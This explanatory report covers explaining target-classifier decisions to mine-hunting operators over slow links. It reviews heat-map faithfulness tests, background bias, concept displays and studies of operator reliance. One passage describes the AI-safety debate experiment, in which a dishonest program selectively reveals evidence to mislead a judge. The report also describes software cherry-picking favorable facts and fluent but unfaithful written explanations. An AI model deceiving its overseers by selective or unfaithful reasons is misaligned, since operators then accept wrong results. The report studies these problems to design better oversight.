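Only 33.3 percent of SonarLLM's sonar captions were good, compared with 12.0 percent for the best of the other models. Captioning is the closest of these tasks to writing an explanation, and an operator could not rely on captions that are poor two times out of three. The test images came from paired sonar and camera recordings rather than from mine hunts, so the figure for half-buried mines could be quite different.

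The model is also large for an underwater vehicle, with 10.3 billion parameters that occupy about 21 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Su and colleagues measured its speed on an A100, a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and report no test on board a vehicle. Smaller networks that produce labels and scores instead of sentences have run on vehicles. Dolph and colleagues mention an earlier NASA project in which a detector on a small drone's computer processed three images a second, and the mine-hunting vehicle in the Portuguese trials analyzed its own sonar images.

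The language model could instead run on the ship, where power and space are less of a problem. The vehicle would then have to send the snippet, and the model would describe the compressed picture, including any detail that compression had added. In either place, a separate language model describes the image and does not explain why the classifier chose its label, so its text is better treated as a second opinion. If the classifier reports a cylinder and the text describes a flat, irregular object, the operator has a reason to look again.

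Text is also an inefficient way to send facts. The sentence about the box-shaped object takes about 80 bytes, but the ship's computer could generate it from a few bytes of measurements. A description as long as those in Su and colleagues' speed test, 128 tokens (words or parts of words), would take roughly 500 bytes.

### How large is each form?

These estimates leave out packet overhead and use the assumptions given above. Real systems could need several times as much.

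| Form | Contents | Estimated bytes | Needs the snippet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full heat map | 11,200 pixels | 11,200 | Yes |
| Coarse heat map | 112 patches, four levels | 28 | Yes |
| Heat map summary | Shares on highlight and shadow | 2 | No |
| Runner-up classes | Four classes with percentages | 6 | No |
| Similar past examples | Three image numbers and distances | 8 | Better with it |
| Measurements and parts | Five measurements, eight parts | 7 | No |
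| Evidence for and against | Eight facts, two identities | 9 | No |
| Written description | One sentence to a paragraph | 80 to 500 | No, if written on the vehicle |

The small forms need few bytes because the ship already holds most of the information: the class names, the library of old images or the list of standard facts. They can therefore convey only what somebody prepared before the mission. A sentence or a picture can convey something nobody expected, which may be worth the extra bytes for an unfamiliar contact.

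### One explanation for several readers

People other than the operator also need reasons. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, which Preece and Cerutti (2019) wrote with colleagues at IBM and the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes six groups: the people who create a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions based on its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose personal data trained it, and examiners such as auditors. A mine hunter who accepts or rejects contacts is both an operator and a decision-maker.

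Their proposal is to pack everything these groups need into one "explanation object" with three layers, from which each reader takes the relevant part:

- **Traceability** connects the explanation to the internal state of the model, so that it isn't entirely a story made up afterward.
- **Justification** relates the features of the input to the result in terms that a person can understand.
- **Assurance** refers to the policies or other requirements that give the reader confidence in the system.

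Preece and Cerutti illustrate these layers of explanation with a scenario about cameras in a marketplace. Software detects what looks like an outbreak of violence, and the system then retrieves sound recordings from the same place, which contain rhythmic chanting. Together, the video and sound indicate a harmless local dance. The traceability layer would identify the movements that looked violent, the justification layer would explain what the activity means, and the assurance layer would show that the system had considered both harmless and aggressive explanations. In one version of the scenario, the software can't recognize the dance and passes the case to a person with local knowledge. Preece and Cerutti report no test of this concept with users.

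The layers don't have to be sent together, which is useful on a slow link. The vehicle could send a justification of a few bytes with each contact, such as the measurements and the runner-up class, and store the heat map, the full scores and the software version on board. If both parts carry the same contact number, an engineer who recovers the vehicle can check whether the reasons the operator received match the record of what the classifier did.

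## Do the reasons describe what the classifier actually did?

Suppose the heat map for the object on the sand is brightest over the shadow. Mine hunters look at shadows too, so the operator finds the map convincing and accepts the label. The map is plausible, meaning it fits what a knowledgeable person expects. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the classifier relied on. If the classifier responded to ripples in the sand, this map is unfaithful. A faithful map would mark the ripples, and it would be far more useful even though it would look wrong to the operator.

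An operator can't tell by looking at a map whether it is faithful to what the classifier did. Bauer and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that the maps for correctly and incorrectly classified images can look much alike. They also don't rate a map as better because it highlights the target, since the network may be using something else. Engineers therefore have to test the maps before the mission, and they have two main ways to do it.

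### Delete the marked pixels

If a heat map is faithful, covering the pixels it marks as important should lower the score more than covering others. One version of the test has four steps:

1. Pick a random set of pixels, *S*, and add up the heat map's values for them.
2. Cover those pixels, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls.
3. Repeat this with many other sets.
4. Calculate the correlation between the totals and the falls.

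The result is corr(Σ *gᵢ*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x_S*)), where *gᵢ* is the map's value for pixel *i* in the set and *x_S* is the image with the set covered. A result near 1 means the map predicts well which pixels matter, while one near 0 means it predicts nothing.

When Bauer and colleagues ran this test on radar images of military vehicles, the results depended on both the heat-map method and the network. Simple gradient maps did poorly on all six networks, while maps made by covering small squares of the image did well on all of them. A third method, deconvolution, looked faithful on only two networks, both from the same family. Bauer and colleagues recommend using several methods and measures.

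The good result for covering squares is less impressive than it seems, because the test repeats the operation that produced the map. The patches themselves may also cause part of the fall in the score. Still, a navy could learn a lot by testing the exact combination of method and network it plans to use, though it would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the network.

### Scramble the network

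The other test changes the network and keeps the image the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) starts with a tiny model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The explanation is the model's gradient, (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes when the learned weights change. The same should hold for a large network. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and draws the heat map again. This can be done to all layers at once, to one layer after another until all are random, or to a single layer while the others keep their learned weights. If the new map closely resembles the old one, the map mostly describes the image and contains little information about the network.

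Some popular methods failed the test. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM to be independent of the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a newer kind of network, explains that a map that simply traces edges can look coherent and have nothing to do with the decision. Such a map would be especially deceptive on sonar images, because the sharpest edges in a snippet are often those of the highlight and the shadow, which a mine hunter hopes to see marked.

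However, passing the test proves little, because a map of random noise, drawn afresh each time, would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test in which each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers knew which object should determine each label. The maps highlighted the correct object. Engineers could build a similar test for sonar from artificial snippets in which, for example, only the shadow distinguishes the classes.

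### What do military classifiers rely on?

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, applied the covering idea to whole regions of an image. Their network recognized ten types of military vehicle in radar images. They blacked out the vehicle, its shadow and the background in every combination and counted how often the network labeled the vehicle correctly. Random guessing would be correct about 10 percent of the time.

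| Still visible | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and background | 65% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
| Background only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the background hurt classification almost as much as hiding the vehicle. Some of the network's reliance on the background may be legitimate, because radar signals that bounce between the vehicle and the ground leave traces around the vehicle that depend on its height. But for some vehicles, the backgrounds in the test images resemble those in the training images. The network identified 70 percent of the BTR-70 troop carriers from the background alone, which would not help it identify a BTR-70 parked somewhere else.

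The shadow mattered least overall, but Belloni and colleagues acknowledge that covering it with black may understate its role. The patches may also push the network toward particular labels. The network recognized 80 percent of the D7 bulldozers from their shadows alone, but none when the background was also visible. It also identified 97 percent of the ZIL trucks from the background alone, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may default to "ZIL" when its classification is uncertain.

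They then compared this network with one trained without randomly shifted copies of the images. The two had similar accuracy (98.5 and 95.1 percent) on images with the vehicles lined up. But when the researchers moved a black square across the images, they found that the better network depended on specific parts, such as turrets and surfaces facing the radar. The other depended on larger, blurrier areas and, for some vehicles, more on the background than on the vehicle. An operator who knew only the networks' accuracy on a standard test set would have had little warning of this.

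*Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image classification* (Basha and Nambiar, 2025) describes a network trained on about 2,500 real and simulated sonar images of ships, planes, mines, people and bare seafloor. The network was right 99 percent of the time and recognized all 80 mines in the test set. But heat maps made with LIME showed that it relied heavily on the texture of the seabed, which is the background in these images.

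To reduce this, they trained the network with a penalty that compares three images at a time: an object *a*, another object of the same class *p*, and a piece of bare seafloor *n*. The penalty is

max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² + *α*)

where *f* now stands for the network's internal features and *α* is a margin. The penalty disappears once the two objects are closer to each other than the first is to the seafloor, by at least the margin. This pushes the network to represent objects by what distinguishes them from the seabed. Accuracy stayed at 99 percent, while the heat maps moved from the seabed onto the objects.

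The maps are the main evidence that retraining changed which parts of the image the network uses, but they are weak evidence. Basha and Nambiar did not report a deletion or scrambling test, and they adjusted LIME as part of the same work, so some of the change in the maps may come from that adjustment. They also describe maps that highlight the seafloor both as misleading and as revealing a hidden bias. If the network was using the seafloor, those maps were accurate and the problem was in the network. The test set also does not show that the retrained network performs better on unfamiliar seabeds. A direct test would be to move the same mines, with their shadows, onto sand, gravel and rock and see whether the labels change.

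### The operator's concepts and the network's features

Even a heat map that correctly shows which pixels the classifier relied on leaves the operator to work out what those pixels mean. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, a paper from the US arms maker Raytheon by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, argues that an analyst checking an automatic target recognition result wants reasons in familiar concepts, such as an aircraft's engines or wings.

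Two kinds of method can explain a classifier's label in terms of concepts, and each has a drawback. In the first, people collect examples of a concept, such as pictures with and without tail fins, and software measures how much the corresponding pattern inside the network contributes to the label. This method finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. In the second, software groups similar image fragments without being given a concept and measures how much each group contributes. It can find something new, but people may not recognize what the fragments in a group have in common. For example, it might show that a mine classifier depends on a texture that sonar analysts have no word for.

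Because the makers of an ATR system may keep its workings secret, Stramandinoli and colleagues also proposed training a second network to imitate it and explaining that network instead. Their prototype counted the engines on aircraft in satellite images. Some of its heat maps marked wings, tails and engines, but others marked the edge of the picture or a single wing. A similar network for counting tail fins did not seem to work properly. Even a clear heat map would explain only the second network, which can give the same labels as the original for different reasons.

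### Why did the car stop?

A more ambitious approach is to build the concepts into the decision. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, a system that does this for a car made by Motional, a driverless taxi developer. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net sits in the middle of the network that plans the car's path and turns the network's internal features into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the last part of the planner then has to use those concepts to decide what to do. A change in the concepts can therefore change the car's path. The driver sees the concepts on a display.

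*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a car that repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone during trials. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one.

Removing the cone was a deletion test on a real road, and it was enough to refute the driver's explanation. The display gave a better explanation, which helped the researchers predict and fix the behavior. It did not show why the planner registered a vehicle, which Tomov, who works for Motional and helped lead the study, attributes to the planner's training data. "Approaching stopped vehicle" accurately described the planner's state but was wrong about what was on the road. The driver could see this through the windshield, but an operator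 20 kilometers from a sonar could not check a classification by sight.

The car also stopped for a cyclist, as the driver expected. This time the display indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. An explanation of one component can be faithful and still not explain what the whole machine did. In mine hunting, an operator with a perfect account of the classifier would still not know that a filter had removed a contact before classification.

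The trials used an experimental planner with known gaps. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that the researchers have not yet shown that such insight arrives early enough for a person to intervene reliably. The concepts would suit a slow link, since 20 of them with a 7-bit score each take only 18 bytes. Training data is the bigger obstacle, because CW-Net learned from 130 million labeled driving scenes, according to MIT News, while the public sonar collection that Kwon and colleagues used has 1,170 images.

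### A few pixels can be enough for a network

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows why the part of an image that the classifier needed could be useless to a person, even though sending only that part would suit a slow link.

Researchers took small color photographs of ten kinds of things, such as ships and birds, and removed pixels step by step, always choosing those whose loss lowered the network's confidence least. They stopped when 5 percent remained, or about 51 of 1,024 pixels. Three networks trained on whole photographs still labeled 92 to 95 percent of these remnants correctly, within half a percentage point of their accuracy on the full pictures, and their average confidence was slightly higher. Four people classified 19 percent of the remnants correctly, compared with about 94 percent for people looking at whole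 photographs.

In a larger set of photographs, a network could recognize a traffic light with at least 90 percent confidence from pixels that were mostly sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of such a network should look like nonsense. A method designed to produce sensible-looking reasons may hide the network's reliance on irrelevant pixels.

The remnants were also specific to each network. One network labeled its own remnants with 94.8 percent accuracy, but another of the same design, trained on the same photographs, labeled those remnants with only 25.8 percent accuracy. This is a problem for stand-ins like the one Stramandinoli and colleagues built, because two networks can give whole images the same labels while depending on different pixels.

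A network's reaction to a nearly blank image may not show much about how it treats a normal one. To address this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone. These did almost as well on the remnants of new photographs as ordinary networks do on whole ones, which suggests that the pixels contain real patterns. But the choice of pixels may also reveal the label, because the first network kept whichever pixels best supported the label it had chosen. If it tended to keep the lower left corner for ships, a new network could learn that rule without learning anything about ships.

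Such pixels would also take almost eight times as much room in a message as a tightly packed tile picture of the whole sonar snippet. Five percent of the snippet's 11,200 pixels is 560, and at 14 bits for each position and 8 for each brightness, they take 1,540 bytes.

### Choosing only the favorable evidence

Selecting which facts to send can mislead the operator even when every fact is true. Suppose the vehicle measures ten independent facts about each contact, and each fact looks mine-like for 30 percent of rocks (the numbers are invented). If the vehicle always sends the same three facts, all three will look mine-like for 2.7 percent of rocks. If it can pick the three that best support a mine label, it will find three mine-like facts for 62 percent of rocks. The operator sees the same convincing message in both cases. Software that sends "the strongest reasons for the label" selects facts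 this way even if no one intends to mislead the operator.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, studied a version of this problem at the AI company OpenAI. They trained a network, the judge, to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Then two programs that could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. In one version, the dishonest program had to name its wrong digit before any pixels were revealed. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows how often the correct digit won.

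| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Chosen by both programs, no fixed claim | Chosen by both programs, claim fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Adding an opponent improved the judge's accuracy, and fixing the claim in advance improved it much more. The last column is not a fair comparison with the first, because the judge had to choose between only two digits instead of ten. But the dishonest program could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked. In no round did a dishonest program choose all the pixels, so the experiment does not show how much one-sided selection alone lowers accuracy.

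In the remaining errors, the judge often mistook a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest program couldn't point out the gap where an 8 would have had a line. A message format with room only for what the sonar detected has the same flaw, because a missing shadow or a missing flat end can be the best evidence that an object is not a mine.

Later research tested debate with written arguments instead of pixels, with mixed results. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one had no short reply, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Parrish and colleagues let judges read the disputed story only briefly and found no significant benefit from debate. Debate did improve judges' accuracy in *Debate Helps Supervise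 Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the judges could not read the story but could question the debaters, who supported their claims with quotations. The 2024 work also improved judges' accuracy, by having language models practice debating each other.

A vehicle on a slow link can't run a debate, but its designers can use the two features that helped most in 2018. Before the mission, they can fix which facts accompany every contact, so that the software can't choose them to suit the label. They can also reserve space for the best evidence against the label. One extra fact from the numbered list described earlier, marked for two identities, takes 9 bits.

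### Are written reasons any more faithful?

A language model can explain a label fluently without accurately describing how the classifier chose it. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which he describes as understandable but possibly inaccurate. He has an interest in the comparison as one of CW-Net's developers, but the two approaches do differ technically. CW-Net's planner has to act on its concepts, whereas text from a separate language model is only another assessment of the label.

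When one model produces both the label and the reason, a reason written after the label can't have caused it. A reason written first may influence the label, because the model generates its answer from everything written so far. But the model might have given the same label with a different reason or none at all.

Engineers can check this with tests similar to those for heat maps. They can change "straight-edged shadow" to "no visible shadow" in the model's text and let it continue from there. If the label is still "mine-like", it probably did not depend on that statement. They can also cover the shadow in the image and see whether the text still mentions it. Or they can add an irrelevant hint to the input, such as a note that an earlier survey had marked a mine there. If the hint changes the label but the text still describes only shadows, the written reasons omit what caused the change.

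## Do explanations help operators accept right results and reject wrong ones?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the operator. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to count the operator's mistakes with and without it. Many also ask people how much they trust the system, but trust is a poor substitute for counting mistakes, because a persuasive explanation can raise trust in wrong results as much as in right ones.

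Suppose the operator judges the 116 flagged contacts from the earlier example, 18 of which are mines, under three conditions (the numbers are invented):

| Sent with the label | Mines accepted | Harmless objects accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 of 18 | 40 of 98 | 1.0 |
| Persuasive explanation | 17 of 18 | 70 of 98 | 1.0 |
| Informative explanation | 17 of 18 | 20 of 98 | 2.4 |

The last column gives the operator's sensitivity, d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*), where *H* is the share of right results the operator accepts, *F* is the share of wrong results accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With the persuasive explanation, the operator finds three more mines but makes 30 more wasted inspections. That may be worthwhile in a mined lane, but the operator could have got the same result without any explanation by being less strict about which results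 to accept. Only the informative explanation makes the operator better at telling right results from wrong ones.

Time and workload also matter, since an extra 10 seconds per contact adds about 19 minutes across the 116 contacts. A final check is to compare the operator's accuracy with the aid's, because an operator who accepts every result from an aid that is right 70 percent of the time will also be right 70 percent of the time.

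### Heat maps for mine hunters

The most direct evidence comes from mine hunting. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, operators classified synthetic aperture sonar images with help ranging from none to automatic target recognition (ATR) with heat maps. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which reports the same findings, lists the measures as the probability of classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions.

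Heat maps did not improve the classifications, and they made the operators slower. Half of the operators nevertheless saw some use in them.

Several things may explain this. The operators could already see the highlight and the shadow in the sonar image, so a map marking them added little. The classifiers performed almost as well as human experts, which left fewer mistakes to catch. And an operator can recognize a suspicious heat map only after learning what the maps look like when the classifier is right.

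The result is discouraging for full heat maps, but it applies less clearly to the two-byte summary described earlier, which takes almost no time to read and could warn an operator who has no image.

### Explaining why the aid makes mistakes

Some explanations describe the aid's weaknesses in general. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) tested one such explanation in three experiments with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. An automated aid helped the students decide whether each slide of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army base, contained a camouflaged soldier.

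At first the students considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

So only some of the added reliance was justified. The explanation corrected an overreaction to a few visible mistakes when the aid was reliable, but made mistakes easier to excuse when the aid was unreliable. A general reason for errors can't show which answers are wrong or how many are wrong.

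A mine hunter who reads that "the classifier sometimes mistakes rocks for mines because their shadows are similar" could react in the same way. The explanation is true, but it makes every false alarm seem understandable. Adding how often this happens would be safer, since people in Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's experiment relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew its true reliability.

### How much should the system disclose?

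Much of the research that favors telling operators more uses a model that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). As Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, explains, it builds on an older theory that a person who understands a situation perceives its elements, grasps what they mean and can predict what will happen next. The SAT model applies the same three levels to what a person needs to know about an automated system:

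- **Level 1** covers what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to be wrong and how well it has done before.

For the object on the sand, level 1 would include the label and position, and level 2 might add that the shadow has a straight edge. Level 3 might add that another pass from the opposite side should show a similar shadow, and that 70 percent of such labels over rock have been wrong.

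Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3 of the model. This would also suit a slow link, because the error rate takes fewer bytes to send than most kinds of reasoning.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) applied the model to a task in which people planned routes for several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. According to Chan, greater transparency improved their performance and trust without increasing their workload or response time. In Helldin's 2014 work on target classification, fighter pilots classified objects without help, with a suggested class, or with a suggested class and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning improved their performance but increased their decision time and workload. It put much more information on the screen, and the pilots thought that training with the system would make them faster.

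### Identifying ships from a drone's report

Chan's own experiment is close to the mine hunter's situation because the recommendation came from a remote sensor. In a simulation, 27 DST Group staff identified ships as friendly, neutral or suspect. Software proposed an identity for each ship from a drone's camera, radar and electronic sensors, and was right 70 percent of the time.

At level 1, participants saw the recommendation and three colored indicators. These showed whether the ship's appearance, its speed and course, and its electronic signals each suggested a threat. Level 2 added a written reason for each color, and level 3 added a prediction. Each participant judged 20 ships at each level. The counts below were calculated from the percentages Chan reports.

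| Shown with the recommendation | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 317 of 378 (84%) | 134 of 162 (83%) |
| Colors and reasons | 354 of 378 (94%) | 123 of 162 (76%) |
| Colors, reasons and predictions | 369 of 378 (98%) | 132 of 162 (81%) |

More transparency helped people accept right recommendations but not reject wrong ones. The dip in the middle row was not statistically significant, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. Workload did not rise with transparency. People accepted right recommendations just as quickly but took longer to reject wrong ones, probably because they had more arguments to rebut.

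The software made mistakes because it lacked information from the ship's own radar and from the identification signals that vessels broadcast, both of which participants had on the same screen. The drone's reasons could all be accurate and still lead to the wrong answer, so participants could not find the mistake by reading them more carefully. They had to check the radar and the identification signals. Many did so at every level, which is why participants rejected about four in five wrong recommendations.

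An operator waiting outside a mined lane usually has no second source of this kind. If the vehicle labels a mine "harmless" because growth on its surface blurs the outline, an explanation that accurately reports the blurred outline will support the wrong label.

The improvement in Chan's experiment would still be valuable for contacts that the classifier correctly flags as "mine-like", because operators would wrongly remove fewer mines from the chart. It would do little for mines that the classifier misses, because there the operator has to reject a wrong label.

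### Reasons compared with confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested reasons and confidence information together. 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or pick the other vehicle.

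In the low-transparency half, the display showed only how much weight the recommender gave to each factor. In the other half, a graph also showed the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had included, so the students could see its mistakes. If it had left out the rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into a tenth of the missions with correct advice, so that the students couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

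The results for the 64 students who did not receive confidence information were:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The pattern matches Chan's, even though the mistakes were now visible. The graph raised correct choices from about 82 to about 87 in 100 missions, almost entirely because students accepted more good advice. They also reported a slightly lower workload, and may have used the graph mainly to finish sooner.

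The students did not seem to choose much better with the low-transparency display, which gave advice without the graph, than with no advice. In 20 practice missions without the recommender, the same students had chosen correctly 84 percent of the time, though they took about two seconds longer than with the low-transparency display.

The other 67 students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Their training explained that these meant 90 and 60 percent, and this was accurate. Confidence information did not improve overall performance with either display, but it did change how the students behaved:

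| Stated confidence | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

The students had reason to be less suspicious of highly confident advice, because only 5 of every 50 such recommendations were wrong. But they accepted the wrong ones more than a third of the time. They could use the confidence scores to decide how suspicious to be, but the scores gave them nothing new to check. A classifier at sea is unlikely to have such well-calibrated scores, so the same behavior could do more harm there.

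Earlier research on showing people an automated aid's confidence is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow it blindly than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Bartlett and McCarley tested several ways of showing an aid's certainty in a task of judging colored dots and found no benefit.

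Gegoff and colleagues (2023) combined transparency with advance notice of how reliable the recommender would be. When people expected an unreliable recommender, reasons helped them accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice. When they expected a reliable one, reasons did not stop them from accepting its mistakes, perhaps because they did not examine the reasons closely. This is somewhat encouraging for the mine hunter, because an operator who knows that only 15.5 percent of flags are right has a strong motive to read the reasons.

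### Boxes, arrows and shades of red

A cue shows the operator where a target might be without giving a reason. It can save a lot of searching but also draw attention away from everything else.

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes a study for the US Air Force in which 12 observers tried to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images. Each of 180 images appeared once with four boxes around possible targets and once without boxes. Overall, the boxes made the observers more confident but not faster or more accurate. When all four boxes marked false alarms, the observers did worse than without boxes.

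See and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment by Jauer and colleagues that varied how many false alarms a detector produced. Operators designated the right target with a probability of 0.67 without the detector, and a detector with three false alarms per image did not change this. The probability rose to 0.90 with one false alarm per image and to 0.93 with none.

A box around a possible target looks the same whether the system is nearly certain or making a weak guess. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) compared boxes with a red tint that was stronger where a neural network was more confident. The tint resembles a heat map, but it shows where a target may be, not which pixels led to a label. People recruited online searched grayscale satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant. Each photograph contained at most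 one restaurant but had six boxes on average, so at best about one box in six was right, much like the flags in the mine example.

In the last of their experiments, 90 people had to mark a location or declare that there was no restaurant, without any hints along the way:

| Help | Restaurants found | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1.90 |
| Boxes | 29% | 2.49 |
| Red tint | 34% | 2.70 |

The network alone had a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.2, depending on its threshold, so people and the network did better together than either did separately. Both kinds of highlighting led people to mark more restaurants that weren't there. When Kneusel and Mozer calculated d′ for each person, the tint's advantage over the boxes was small and of borderline statistical significance.

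The tint had another advantage in an earlier experiment, where a buzzer sounded after each wrong click. People with the tint found more of the restaurants to which the network had given low confidence than people with boxes or no help. People can take the absence of a box to mean that there is nothing to see, but a faint tint still prompts them to look. However, people with the tint spent 11.3 seconds on photographs with no restaurant, compared with 9.4 seconds for people without help.

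These people were beginners at the task, and experts may gain less. Kneusel and Mozer cite a large study of practicing radiologists in which computer highlighting did not make breast-cancer screening more accurate, although laboratory studies had found benefits. In another experiment, highlighting the wrong place in an image led to twice as many missed cancers as highlighting nothing.

### The best cue caused the most blind following

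Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested whether a more effective cue is also harder to resist. Fifty-six students wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the real world. They studied a picture of a small block model for 5 seconds, then searched for the model among 48 similar ones around a room. They worked without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that always pointed toward the target, a small map that marked its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view.

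If inspecting one object takes *T* seconds, a search among *n* objects takes about *a* + *nT*/2 seconds, because on average people find the target halfway through. A perfect pointer reduces this to *a* + *T*. The term *a* includes the time people spend confirming that they have found the right object, which they can shorten only by checking less carefully.

For half of the students, 17 percent of the cues were wrong. On those trials the target was missing, and the cue led to a similar model that differed in color and shape. The correct response was to report that the target wasn't there.

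| Cue | Correct answers when the cue was right | Correct answers when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

When the aid was wrong, people did about as badly with the small map as with the arrow. Both also made people faster than they were without help, while the picture made them slower. People with the picture could compare every detail with the object in front of them, but those with the arrow or the map had to compare the object with a fading memory.

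If these percentages stayed the same at other error rates, the arrow would lead to more correct answers overall until about 23 percent of the cues were wrong, and the picture would lead to more above that rate. The picture would become the better choice at a much lower error rate if following a wrong cue did more harm than missing a right one. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the 23 percent figure is uncertain, but the gap between 13 and 43 percent is large.

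An earlier experiment that Warden and colleagues describe found the same pattern among soldiers, who received cues to possible enemy targets that were right 85 percent of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display when the cue was right, and misled them more when it marked a false target. Headset cues also made them more likely to overlook serious threats that had no cue.

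In mine hunting, the stored example images described earlier are a close equivalent to the picture, and an operator can compare them with a snippet of the contact. The experiment suggests that operators who did this would take longer than with a label alone but would catch more mistakes.

### Talking to the explanation

Language models let operators ask questions about a result. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared asking questions with reading an ordinary display of reasons. The 57 participants had experience with AI but were not drone operators. Each judged 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on a drone's network, and the system was right about 14 of them. The researchers chose alerts for which the system's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

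One group received only the system's verdict. Another had a dashboard showing which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The last group could ask a language model for the same information in ordinary words. All participants answered before and after using their tools, so the researchers could see when someone changed their mind.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
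|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the system's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both types of explanation improved accuracy, but only to barely above the 70 percent that people would have reached by accepting every verdict. Most of the improvement seems to have come from following the system more often, including when it was wrong. When the system contradicted a correct answer, people in the conversation group abandoned it almost nine times out of ten.

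The group that used the conversation also rated it slightly higher for usefulness, trust and understanding than the other group rated the dashboard. If Nguyen and colleagues had collected only ratings, the conversation would have looked like the better design. They suggest that a fluent answer may make people less inclined to inspect the evidence behind it.

The effects in the statistical tests of reliance are stronger than 57 people with such varied results would normally produce. The accuracy figures do not have this problem. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that explanations can increase both good and bad reliance more strongly than it supports any exact estimate of how much worse a conversation is.

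### Does it help to make checking cheaper?

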